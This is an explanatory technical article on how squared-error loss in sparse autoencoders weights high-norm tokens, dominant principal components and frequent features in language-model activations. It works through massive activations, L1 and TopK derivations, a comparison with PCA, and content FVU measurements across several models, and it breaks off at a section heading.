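# How mean-squared error weights frequent directions and high-norm tokens in sparse autoencoders

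## Sparse autoencoders, token norms and massive activations

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each activation, a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers, as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one recognisable property of the text, so that a person can see what the model has represented at a given word by looking at the few directions in use there. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks into parts that people can understand.

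A sparse autoencoder is trained to bring the rebuilt vector close to the original, usually by minimizing squared error, which is the squared length of the difference between the two. Squared error can cause problems with language-model activations because they differ widely in length and vary more in some directions than in others. In many models, a few activation values on a few tokens reach ten thousand times the typical size, and because the error is squared, those tokens can outweigh the rest of the text in the training loss.

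### The residual stream

A transformer language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector of fixed length $d$, which is 4,096 in LLaMA2-7B. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer holds an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on every position separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

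$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i))$$

Here $h_i$ is the vector that enters block $i$, $F_i$ is the block, and RMSNorm is a rescaling step explained below. The running sum is called the residual stream. Each block only adds to this stream, so what an early block adds stays there until a later block adds its opposite. Most of the autoencoders discussed here take their activations from this stream at one layer.

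### The autoencoder and its loss

The obvious place to look for meaning in a network is the single neuron, and it works badly. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Their explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, and gets away with it because few features are present at once. If that is right, an activation $x$ is roughly a fixed vector plus a short weighted sum:

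$$x \approx b + \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

with most of the $z_j$ equal to zero. The autoencoder has to find the directions $d_j$ and, for each activation, the weights. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as two lines:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

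The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a learned bias $b_{\text{pre}}$ from the activation and takes the dot product of the result with each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, which has one row per latent. The ReLU then sets negative values to zero. The second line is the decoder. It multiplies each latent's value by that latent's direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, normally of length one), sums the results and adds $b_{\text{pre}}$ back. Subtracting $b_{\text{pre}}$ in the encoder removes anything that is constant across all activations before the latents are computed.

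Squared error alone would leave the autoencoder free to switch on thousands of latents per token, which nobody could interpret. The older remedy is an L1 penalty, the sum of the latent values times a constant $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The penalty makes sparse solutions cheap, though it also pushes every surviving latent value towards zero, and someone has to tune $\lambda$. Gao and colleagues replaced it with a hard limit. Their TopK encoder keeps the $k$ largest values on each token and zeroes the others,

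$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}))$$

and the loss shrinks to the squared error by itself. They took this as far as 16 million latents on GPT-4. (At such sizes many latents can stop activating altogether; the field calls these dead.)

BatchTopK loosens the limit. It pools the candidate values $a_{tj}$ of all latents $j$ on all $B$ tokens $t$ in a batch and keeps the $kB$ largest:

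$$z_{tj} = a_{tj} \ \text{ if } a_{tj} \ge \tau, \text{ otherwise } 0, \qquad \tau = \text{the } kB\text{-th largest value in the batch}$$

One token may then have 200 active latents and its neighbour 10. After training there is no batch to rank, so the autoencoder applies a threshold tracked during training (Delisle and Tan, 2026, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*).

Two numbers summarise a trained autoencoder. L0 is the average count of active latents per token:

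$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}\, \lVert z \rVert_0$$

TopK fixes it at $k$ or just under. The fraction of variance unexplained, FVU, compares the squared error with that of a baseline which outputs the mean activation $\bar{x}$ every time:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

An FVU of zero means the reconstruction is perfect, and an FVU of one means it is no better than the baseline. Some papers report $1 - \mathrm{FVU}$ as "variance explained", and the normalised error in Gao and colleagues is the same ratio as FVU. The numerator and denominator are both averages of squared lengths, so a token with a large enough norm can dominate both.

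### Why blocks respond to direction and hardly to length

RMSNorm, short for root-mean-square normalisation, sits at the entrance of every block in the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\; \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

A learned gain then multiplies each coordinate. Doubling $h$ leaves the output unchanged because the factor cancels. The next block therefore gets the same normalized input from two tokens whose activations point the same way, even if one activation is a hundred times longer. GPT-2 and Phi-2 use the older LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates but discards length in the same way.

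Length still matters in the residual stream itself, where it determines how far an update can turn the vector. An update of length 10 at right angles to an activation of length 25 turns it by 22 degrees, but the same update turns an activation of length 3,000 by only a fifth of a degree. A token with a very long activation therefore keeps almost the same direction through many layers of updates of this size.

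An autoencoder trained on the residual stream receives activations before this normalisation. Unless its designers rescale the inputs, its squared error depends on each activation's norm, which the next block removes when it normalises its input.

### How large, and where

Two papers with different lead authors named Sun supply most of what researchers know about very large values in the stream. Mingjie Sun's came first. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call an entry of the stream a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median magnitude at that layer. (They use "activation" for a single number, so a massive activation is one entry of a token's vector, and the rest of the vector may be quite ordinary.) Their measurements for three models, at one middle layer each:

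| Model | Four largest magnitudes | Median | Dimensions | Tokens affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622; 1,547; 802; 477 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 | first token; first full stop or newline |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264; 781; 51; 50.5 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 | first token only |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100; 5,296; 1,015; 468 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 | first token; delimiters; some words such as "and" and "of" |

In LLaMA2-13B, only the first two values qualify. LLaMA2-70B has values above 15,000, and *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemma-3 overflows the 16-bit number format, whose maximum is about 65,000. In the LLaMA2-7B row, 2,622 is 1.69 times 1,547, and 802 is 1.68 times 477. Such similar ratios would be expected if 2,622 and 1,547 occur on one token and 802 and 477 on the other, with the two dimensions keeping a fixed ratio.

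Whether the first token develops massive activations depends far more on its position than on which token it is. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Shangwen Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) put every vocabulary item at the start of the input in seven models and counted how many developed massive activations. The lowest share was 98.4%, in the two Qwen2.5 models. In Llama 3 8B, 127,956 of 128,256 items developed them. The exceptions are mostly rare characters whose embeddings barely changed during training. Many models place a beginning-of-sequence token (BOS) in the first position, and BOS then carries the large values. Mingjie Sun and colleagues found that adding BOS did not change which positions and dimensions had massive activations in the two smaller LLaMA2 models, but in Mixtral some of the massive activations moved to BOS.

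### How early layers write them

The values appear abruptly. In LLaMA2-7B they appear in the output of layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32, and then vanish. In LLaMA2-13B they appear in layer 4. Shangwen Sun and colleagues traced them to the feed-forward blocks of these same layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the feed-forward blocks of layers 4 and 5 produce them together. Near the end of the network, one or more blocks cancel them by adding values of the same size with the opposite sign.

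The feed-forward block in these models computes

$$F(\tilde{h}) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\tilde{h}) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\tilde{h})\big)$$

where $\tilde{h}$ is the normalised input, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. On the tokens that develop massive activations, SiLU does in fact leave its input nearly as it was. What remains is a product of two linear functions of the same vector, which makes each output coordinate $k$ a quadratic form in $\tilde{h}$. For the few dimensions that carry massive activations, a single eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ dominates that form, and all of them share almost the same eigenvector $s$. With $\theta$ the angle between $s$ and the input,

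$$F(\tilde{h})_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s^\top \tilde{h})^2 = \lambda_k\, d \cos^2\theta$$

(The paper prints the last step without the square.) Most tokens are nearly perpendicular to $s$ and don't produce massive activations. When a token lines up with $s$, all the affected dimensions jump together, in proportions set by their $\lambda_k$.

Tokens in these models can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so the first token attends only to itself. Its attention block therefore reduces to a fixed linear map, identical for every prompt, which training has shaped to push the vector towards $s$. Full stops and newlines also move towards $s$ because early attention heads put unusual weight on the delimiter itself, so these tokens attend mostly to themselves, much as the first token does.

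More recently, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, find that one coordinate of the input to this feed-forward block, fixed for a given model, controls whether the massive activations appear. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* also traces them to one layer and attributes them jointly to its RMSNorm and its feed-forward weights. These accounts seem compatible with the quadratic one if $s$ depends heavily on a single coordinate. The quadratic amplifier is efficient, but large activations can arise without it. When Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, the largest value was 3,818 with the usual feed-forward design and 637 with only attention blocks.

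### What they do for the model

Mingjie Sun and colleagues tested this by overwriting the massive activations at the layer where they first appear. Setting four massive activations to zero in LLaMA2-7B sent perplexity, the standard measure of prediction error, to infinity, and average accuracy on five question-answering tasks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized entries had no effect. When they instead set the massive activations to their averages over 100 sequences, perplexity on WikiText stayed at 5.47 and accuracy was 68.94%. The model therefore depends on these values being present but hardly at all on how they vary between texts, so they work as constants, like the bias term in a linear layer.

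The constant feeds into attention. An attention head spreads a total weight of one over the tokens it can see, and many heads put most of that weight on the first token, whatever it is. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) called such tokens attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. In a small model they trained with a dedicated sink token at the start of every sample, attention settled on that token across layers and heads. RMSNorm links the large values to this behaviour by making sink tokens look nearly identical to the attention block. Suppose the top two values in the LLaMA2-7B figures sit on one token, which then has a norm of about 3,040. Normalisation turns 2,622 into 55 and 1,547 into 33, while a median entry of 0.2 becomes 0.004. This removes almost everything specific to the token, so the attention block receives nearly the same vector from every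 such token. A head that attends to one adds the same small contribution each time, which carries little information specific to the input.

Mingjie Sun and colleagues found evidence suggesting that massive activations exist to create sinks. When they gave each head of a GPT-2 model an extra learned key and value as an explicit bias, the massive activations disappeared with no loss of performance. A sink token did not have this effect, nor did three other forms of bias. But the 2026 experiments show that massive activations and sinks can each exist without much of the other. Adding a second RMSNorm at each block's output cut the largest value from 3,818 to 520 but barely changed the sink ratio, a measure of how widespread sinks are among the heads, which went from 46.0% to 44.7%. Computing the training loss only at positions beyond the first 1,024 lowered the sink ratio to 13% while the largest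 value rose to 38,470. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* also disputes that massive activations are the main cause of sinks, and argues that the two jointly keep attention from blending tokens too much. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano et al., 2026) gives massive activations an even larger role, as the means by which a model limits mixing and compresses its representations in the middle layers.

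The dispute matters less for an autoencoder than the zero-versus-mean result. A reconstruction put back into the running model has to get these values roughly right, or the model fails. But the values carry almost no information about the text, so researchers can learn little about features from the latents that reconstruct them.

### Three things that look alike

"Outliers", "large norms" and "dominant directions" are different things, though papers on this subject use the terms almost interchangeably. A toy case with one coordinate and a hundred tokens shows how they differ.

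Suppose a coordinate equals 50 on every token. Its variance is zero, so the bias $b_{\text{pre}}$ absorbs this constant offset, and the offset doesn't affect FVU because the baseline already includes the mean. Mingjie Sun and colleagues found a similar case in the image model MAE ViT-L, where dimension 927 is uniformly large across all patches.

Now let the coordinate be 50 on one token, giving it a large norm, and 0 on the other ninety-nine. The mean is only 0.5, so a bias cannot absorb the 50, and the variance is $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 50^2 = 24.75$. Finally, let the coordinate be $+5$ on half of the tokens and $-5$ on the rest. The variance is almost the same, at 25, but no token stands out, and removing any one of them would barely change it. Both of these cases produce a direction with large variance, and we cannot distinguish them by their variances alone.

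A dimension that has value $M$ on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and zero elsewhere, has variance $p(1-p)M^2$. The largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B averages 2,557. Even if it occurs only once in a 4,096-token sequence, it gives its dimension a variance of about 1,600, while an ordinary dimension has a variance well under 1. Delisle and Tan cut the text into 128-token pieces, which makes first positions 32 times as common and raises the variance to about 51,000.

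The "outlier features" described in research on model compression are a separate phenomenon. Dettmers and colleagues defined them as dimensions whose values exceed 6 on a sizeable share of tokens and layers. Using that definition, Mingjie Sun and colleagues found 10 such dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which carries a massive activation. Whether an outlier feature counts as an offset or as variance depends on how much its value fluctuates.

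The standard name for the direction of greatest variance is the first principal component, PC1:

$$v_1 = \arg\max_{\lVert v \rVert = 1} \mathbb{E}\big[(v^\top (x - \bar{x}))^2\big]$$

How much a single position contributes to the variance along the first principal component (PC1) varies by model. Delisle and Tan find that PC1 holds 97% of the activation variance in Llama-3.1-8B, but 3% when they exclude the first position. In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 still holds 99.7% after the same exclusion.

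## How squared error divides its weight among tokens, directions and features

The errors of a trained autoencoder can be arranged in a table with one row per token and one column per direction. Each cell holds the squared error on that token along that direction, and the training loss is the sum of all the cells divided by the number of tokens. Adding up a row gives one token's contribution to the loss, and adding up a column gives one direction's. A feature covers only part of a column, because it has a direction but appears on only some of the tokens.

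### Tokens count by their squared norm

Write $e_t = x_t - \hat{x}_t$ for the error on token $t$, and let the relative error $r_t$ be the fraction of the token's squared norm that the reconstruction misses:

$$r_t = \frac{\lVert e_t \rVert^2}{\lVert x_t \rVert^2}, \qquad \text{share of the loss}_t = \frac{r_t \lVert x_t \rVert^2}{\sum_s r_s \lVert x_s \rVert^2}$$

If every token has the same relative error $r$, $r$ cancels and each token's share of the loss equals its share of the total squared norm.

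Equal relative error across activations is a natural starting assumption for a TopK autoencoder. If the bias $b_{\text{pre}}$ is zero, doubling an activation doubles all the candidate latent values and keeps their ranking the same, so the reconstruction and the error also double. The squared error quadruples, while the relative error stays the same. Two activations that point the same way, with lengths 1 and 100, therefore have weights of 1 and 10,000 in the loss.

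Suppose there are 999 tokens of norm 1 and one of norm 100. The large token has a squared norm of 10,000 and the others add up to 999, so it accounts for 91% of the total squared norm. Even if the autoencoder fits the large token much better than the rest, with a relative squared error of 1% against 20%, that token still makes up a third of the loss, because it contributes $0.01 \times 10{,}000 = 100$ to the summed error and the other 999 contribute about 200 in total.

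Relative error is a fraction of the squared norm, so 1% here means an error vector of length 10. That is a tenth of the large activation's length and ten times the length of any other activation in the set. If training shrinks this error to length 1, the token's share falls to 0.5%.

Real models can be more lopsided than this example. The largest token in LLaMA2-7B has a norm of about 3,040 if the model's two biggest values occur in the same token. An ordinary token there has a norm of roughly 20, assuming its entries follow a bell curve with the measured median magnitude of 0.2. One large token would then hold about 85% of the squared norm in a 4,096-token sequence and over 99% in a 128-token piece. Gao and colleagues avoid this by scaling every activation to a norm of one before computing any error, which evens out the rows of the table but not the columns.

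### Directions count by their variance

Let $v_1, \dots, v_d$ be perpendicular directions of length one that span the activation space. By Pythagoras, the squared length of an error is the sum of its squared components along them. Write $\sigma_i^2$ for the variance of the activations along $v_i$, and $f_i$ for the fraction of that variance which the autoencoder leaves unexplained. Averaging over tokens gives

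$$\mathbb{E}\lVert e \rVert^2 = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[(v_i^\top e)^2\big] = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 f_i, \qquad \mathrm{FVU} = \sum_i w_i f_i, \quad w_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

FVU is thus an average of the fraction of variance unexplained along each direction, weighted by that direction's variance. A direction with ten times the standard deviation of another counts a hundred times as much. The total is the same for any set of perpendicular axes, but the weights are most unequal along the principal components. Delisle and Tan therefore use this identity to separate the error along PC1 from the error in all other directions.

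In one set of Qwen-2.5-7B activations, the first principal component (PC1) holds 99.9% of the variance. If an autoencoder starts with the same relative error in every direction and then halves its squared error in all directions except PC1, its loss falls by 0.05%.

### Features count by frequency times squared size

Suppose a feature fires with probability $p$, has a direction of length one, and takes the value $a$ when it fires. Suppose also that it is isolated, meaning that its direction is perpendicular to the directions of all other features. If the dictionary has no latent for it, the error on every token where it fires contains a component of length $a$ in that direction. The component is perpendicular to whatever else went wrong on the token, so it adds exactly $a^2$ to the squared error. Leaving the feature out therefore costs

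$$\text{cost} = p\;\mathbb{E}\big[a^2 \mid \text{feature fires}\big]$$

(With a bias and a fixed $a$, the cost is the variance $p(1-p)a^2$, which is almost the same for a rare feature.)

Three example features illustrate this weighting. Feature A fires on 10% of tokens with size 2, as a common grammatical property might. Feature B is a rare concept that the model represents strongly, firing on 0.01% of tokens with size 10. Feature C behaves like a massive activation and fires on 0.5% of tokens with size 100. Leaving them out adds 0.4, 0.01 and 50 to the mean squared error, respectively. C adds 125 times as much error as A, though it fires a twentieth as often. B is five times as large as A when it fires but adds only a fortieth as much error. To match A, B would have to fire forty times as often or reach a size of about 63.

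Squared error weights a feature in proportion to its frequency and to the square of its size. Neither quantity measures whether a person would find the feature informative or how much the model's output depends on it.

### The cutoff that an L1 penalty adds

An L1 penalty changes what a latent is worth. On a token where the feature has value $a$, a latent with value $z \ge 0$ leaves a squared error of $(a-z)^2$ and pays a penalty of $\lambda z$. Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives

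$$-2(a - z) + \lambda = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad z^\star = \max\!\left(a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\ 0\right)$$

When $a$ exceeds $\lambda/2$, the remaining loss is $(\lambda/2)^2 + \lambda(a - \lambda/2) = \lambda a - \lambda^2/4$. Without the latent it would have been $a^2$. The gain from having the latent is the difference between the two, averaged over tokens:

$$\text{gain} = p\left(a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2 \ \text{ if } a > \tfrac{\lambda}{2}, \qquad \text{otherwise } 0$$

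The penalty applies only on tokens where the latent is active, so $p$ multiplies both the penalty and the reduction in error and doesn't affect the cutoff. A latent for a feature smaller than $\lambda/2$ doesn't lower the loss, even if the feature fires on half of all tokens.

| Feature | Fires on | Size | Gain at λ = 0 | Gain at λ = 2 | Gain at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
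| B | 0.01% | 10 | 0.01 | 0.0081 | 0.0064 |
| C | 0.5% | 100 | 50 | 49.0 | 48.0 |

At $\lambda = 4$ the penalty removes A entirely and keeps B, though without the penalty A was worth forty times as much as B. C hardly changes.

Features above the cutoff stay active, but their values are too low by $\lambda/2$. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) calls this shrinkage. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeats a test for it that Gao and colleagues proposed. The test freezes the decoder and the choice of active latents on each token, then adjusts the latents' values to minimise squared error. For an L1 autoencoder, the adjustment closed 91% of the reconstruction gap and raised the values by nearly a quarter on average. For a TopK autoencoder, the average value did not change, as expected without a penalty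 that pushes values down.

### Potential loss and marginal gain

The error from leaving a feature out is the most that the first latent can remove. But a dictionary has thousands of latents, and where the next one goes depends on how much it would reduce the error given the latents already there.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, turn training into an allocation problem of this kind. If $n_i$ latents serve feature $i$, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss that remains on it when it fires, the whole loss and the marginal gain from one more latent are

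$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}] = \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \text{marginal gain}_i = p_i\,\big[L_i(n_i) - L_i(n_i + 1)\big]$$

with the $n_i$ adding up to the size of the dictionary. In their simplest case every feature has size 1 and one latent captures it completely. The first latent gains $p_i(1-\lambda)$ and the second gains nothing, so the best dictionary of $N$ latents holds the $N$ most frequent features. (They leave shrinkage out. With it the exact L1 gain at size 1 is $p_i(1-\lambda/2)^2$, slightly more.) If frequencies fall off as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, the kind of power law that researchers observe when they train larger autoencoders.

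When features differ in size and there is no penalty, each feature's weight is $p_i a_i^2$ instead of $p_i$. C gets the first latent, which reduces the error by 50. A second latent for C would not reduce it further, so A gets the second latent and B gets the third. C's large weight puts it first, but this moves the other features back by only one place.

Delisle and Tan find that the first principal component (PC1) carries 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers they study, but error along it makes up less than 0.3% of the total reconstruction error. Once an autoencoder has captured such a direction, reconstructing it better would reduce the total error by almost nothing, so high variance alone is poor evidence that a direction is taking up much of the dictionary.

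In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) had already worked out a general rule of this kind for the related question of how a network divides its limited dimensions among features. They define a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension it has to itself, between 0 and 1. At the minimum of the loss, all partly represented features have the same marginal gain from extra capacity. A feature whose marginal gain stays above that level gets a full dimension, and one whose gain starts below it gets none. Partial representation requires diminishing returns, since with increasing returns each feature gets either a full dimension or none.

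A dictionary may discover few features if adding latents to a common one brings slowly diminishing returns. Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on points around a circle, which form a two-dimensional feature, unlike the earlier one-dimensional ones. The loss kept dropping as they added latents, each covering a shorter arc, and levelled off only after dozens. They then simulated a dictionary in which the most frequent feature's loss fell as $n^{-\beta}$ with $n$ latents, while every other feature needed only one latent. With $\beta$ far below $\alpha$, a dictionary of 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features, because the most frequent feature took up nearly all the remaining latents.

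Whether real activations contain such features is unsettled. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance from the centre vary as well as the angle, the loss levelled off early and the pile-up did not occur. They say they cannot tell which case language models resemble. Better reconstruction does not help answer this question either. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by covering the space densely with latents, but would reveal no structure.

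### The comparison with principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) applies the variance weighting in its purest form. Take away the sparsity rule and the ReLU, so that encoder and decoder are both linear, and allow $M$ latents. As Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note, PCA then minimises the reconstruction loss. It keeps the $M$ directions of highest variance, and its error is the variance of everything it drops:

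$$\min \mathbb{E}\lVert e \rVert^2 = \sum_{i > M} \sigma_i^2$$

If A, B and C fire independently in perpendicular directions, those directions are the principal components, with variances of 0.36, 0.01 and about 49.8. PCA picks them in the order C, A, B, as does an unpenalised sparse autoencoder that uses one latent for each.

PCA has at most $d$ components and uses the same $M$ of them on every token, so a direction that matters on one token in ten thousand takes up one of the $M$ places on every other token too. A sparse autoencoder can have many times $d$ latents and use a different few on each token, so B's latent takes up one of the $k$ active places only when B is present. This makes rare features much easier to include, but when the dictionary has too few latents for every feature, the loss still prioritizes features by frequency times squared size.

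Delisle and Tan compared sparse autoencoders with PCA at 64 active coefficients, with dictionaries four times as wide as the activations. The autoencoders beat both ordinary 64-component PCA and an adaptive version of it, but still left 12% to 33% of the variance outside the first principal component unexplained.

### One strong direction against many weak ones

Sparsity has a preference of its own, which the variance weighting does not predict. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, prove this in a small model. They were interested in latents that seem to track reasoning but may only detect a word such as "wait", which often appears in reasoning text. Their activation has two parts:

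$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The first is a fixed cue of size $a$ along one direction. The second is Gaussian noise spread evenly over $m$ other perpendicular directions, scaled so that its expected squared length is $b^2$ for any $m$. The noise represents all the ways one piece of reasoning could be phrased. The autoencoder has a perfect dictionary, with one latent for every direction, so any loss of information has to come from the sparsity rule.

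Under an L1 penalty the cue comes back as $a - \lambda/2$, as in the derivation above. The same cutoff applies to each of the $m$ noise coordinates, whose typical size is only $b/\sqrt{m}$. The expected squared length that survives is at most

$$b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\; \frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}$$

which shrinks exponentially as $m$ grows. Let $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$. The cue comes back as 0.9 and keeps 81% of its squared length. The exact expression in their proof gives, for the spread-out part, 59% with 10 directions, 15% with 100 and 0.02% with 1,000.

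TopK has no fixed cutoff, so its version of the result is milder. It keeps the cue at full size whenever the cue ranks among the $k$ largest coordinates. Of the spread-out part it keeps an expected fraction of at most

$$\frac{k}{m}\,\big(2\ln(2m) + 2\big)$$

For $k = 32$ and 1,000 weak directions, this bound is 55%. The bound is loose, and a direct calculation for Gaussian values gives about 20%.

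When $a = b$, the cue and the spread-out part have the same expected squared length, so squared error alone would weight them equally. The asymmetry comes from the selection of latents, which compares coordinates one at a time and drops each weak coordinate because it is too small. Changing how the loss weights tokens would not remove the asymmetry.

Ma and colleagues call the model intentionally simplified. It describes ideal decoding with a finished dictionary and does not cover training. Gaussian noise is also about the hardest case for a sparse code, because no combination of coordinates recurs. If phrasings came in recurring clusters, a wider dictionary could give each cluster its own latent. Their experiments are consistent with the theory but don't test it directly. Across 22 configurations, 45% to 90% of the candidate reasoning latents activated after they inserted a few associated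 tokens into text that contained no reasoning.

### When features overlap

The cost formula for a single feature assumed that it was isolated. Under superposition the directions of many features overlap, and then costs no longer add up. If two features with values $a_1$ and $a_2$ fire together at an angle $\theta$ and the dictionary lacks both, the squared error is

$$a_1^2 + a_2^2 + 2 a_1 a_2 \cos\theta$$

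The last term can make the pair cost more than the two features separately, or much less if they point in opposite directions.

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give an example with three features in two dimensions. The first feature has its own axis, and the second and third point in opposite directions along the other. Their true values are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The second and third nearly cancel, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2), and the autoencoder returns feature values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Even without an L1 penalty, it shrinks the strongest feature to a fifth of its true value and sets the third to zero. These values still reconstruct the activation exactly, so the squared error is zero and training doesn't correct them. Cui and colleagues prove that recovery becomes complete when features are so sparse that they almost never fire together.

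Michaud and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their allocation model, which requires features to be perpendicular and each latent to represent only one feature. Feature absorption breaks the second condition. A latent for a general property, such as starting with S, does not activate on particular words because a more specific latent already covers them.

A synthetic test shows how strongly the weighting by frequency affects which features an autoencoder recovers when features far outnumber dimensions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) built activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features of similar size, with about 20 active at a time. Each autoencoder had 3,200 latents, enough for every feature to have one. In the more realistic of the two settings, the features' firing probabilities ranged from about 6% down to 0.0003%. All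 four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three types recovered 7% to 9%. The features each type recovered were almost exclusively the most frequent ones.

Each feature's frequency times its squared size explains much of that pattern. With probabilities distributed as in this test, the most frequent 9% of features account for about 59% of the total expected squared size, while the rarest 57% account for 1.4%. An autoencoder could therefore miss more than half of the features and still capture nearly all of the squared size.

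Differences in feature frequency cannot explain BatchTopK's failure in the other setting, where all 3,200 features fired equally often. BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance and found three features, while TopK, with the same squared error and the same number of latents, recovered 99.9% of them. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's hard limit on active latents for every token leaves training less room to settle on alternative representations.

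## What happens when one direction holds nearly all the variance

The features in that synthetic test had similar sizes, so no direction dominated the variance. In the middle layers of language models one direction usually does, and Delisle and Tan examined the consequences in ten models: GPT-2, four Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-7B, two Llama-3.1 models and two Gemma-2 models. They trained TopK autoencoders with $k = 64$ on 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text, in pieces of at most 128 tokens. Each dictionary had four times as many latents as the activation has dimensions, which comes to between 2,048 and 32,768. For most models they repeated the training with five random seeds. (A seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the training batches.)

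### Total error and content error

Since FVU is an average over directions weighted by their variance, it splits into one term for PC1, with weight $w_1$, and one for all other directions together, with weight $1 - w_1$. Delisle and Tan call the FVU of those other directions the content FVU. It is the squared error outside PC1 divided by the variance outside PC1:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

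Trained autoencoders rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term nearly vanishes, which leaves

$$\frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}}{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1}$$

The right-hand side is the dominance factor. It matched the measured ratio to within 0.2% in all nine models where Delisle and Tan checked it.

| Model | PC1 share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU | Ratio |
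|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.00037 | 0.330 | 892 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 31 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 | 26 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 0.0128 | 0.284 | 22 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 0.0103 | 0.149 | 14 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 0.0204 | 0.113 | 5.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.0467 | 0.208 | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 3.3 |

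In Qwen-2.5-7B, $w_1$ is 0.99888, so 0.00112 of the variance lies outside PC1. The autoencoder misses 33% of that, which is $0.00112 \times 0.33 = 0.00037$ of the total variance, so its reported variance explained is 99.96%. A dictionary that reconstructed PC1 exactly and output the mean in all other directions would score 99.89%. What the autoencoder learned about the other 3,583 dimensions therefore raises its score by only about 0.07 percentage points.

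The total score also reverses comparisons between models. Qwen has the lowest total FVU in the table but the highest content FVU. Two dictionaries trained on the same activations keep their order because the same factor shrinks both scores, but a large difference in content FVU may disappear when the total scores are rounded.

Content FVU corrects the weighting of directions but not of tokens, because it is still a squared-error measure. In Qwen, the 1.9% of tokens with the largest norms account for about a quarter of the error outside PC1.

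### The most important latents fail to recur

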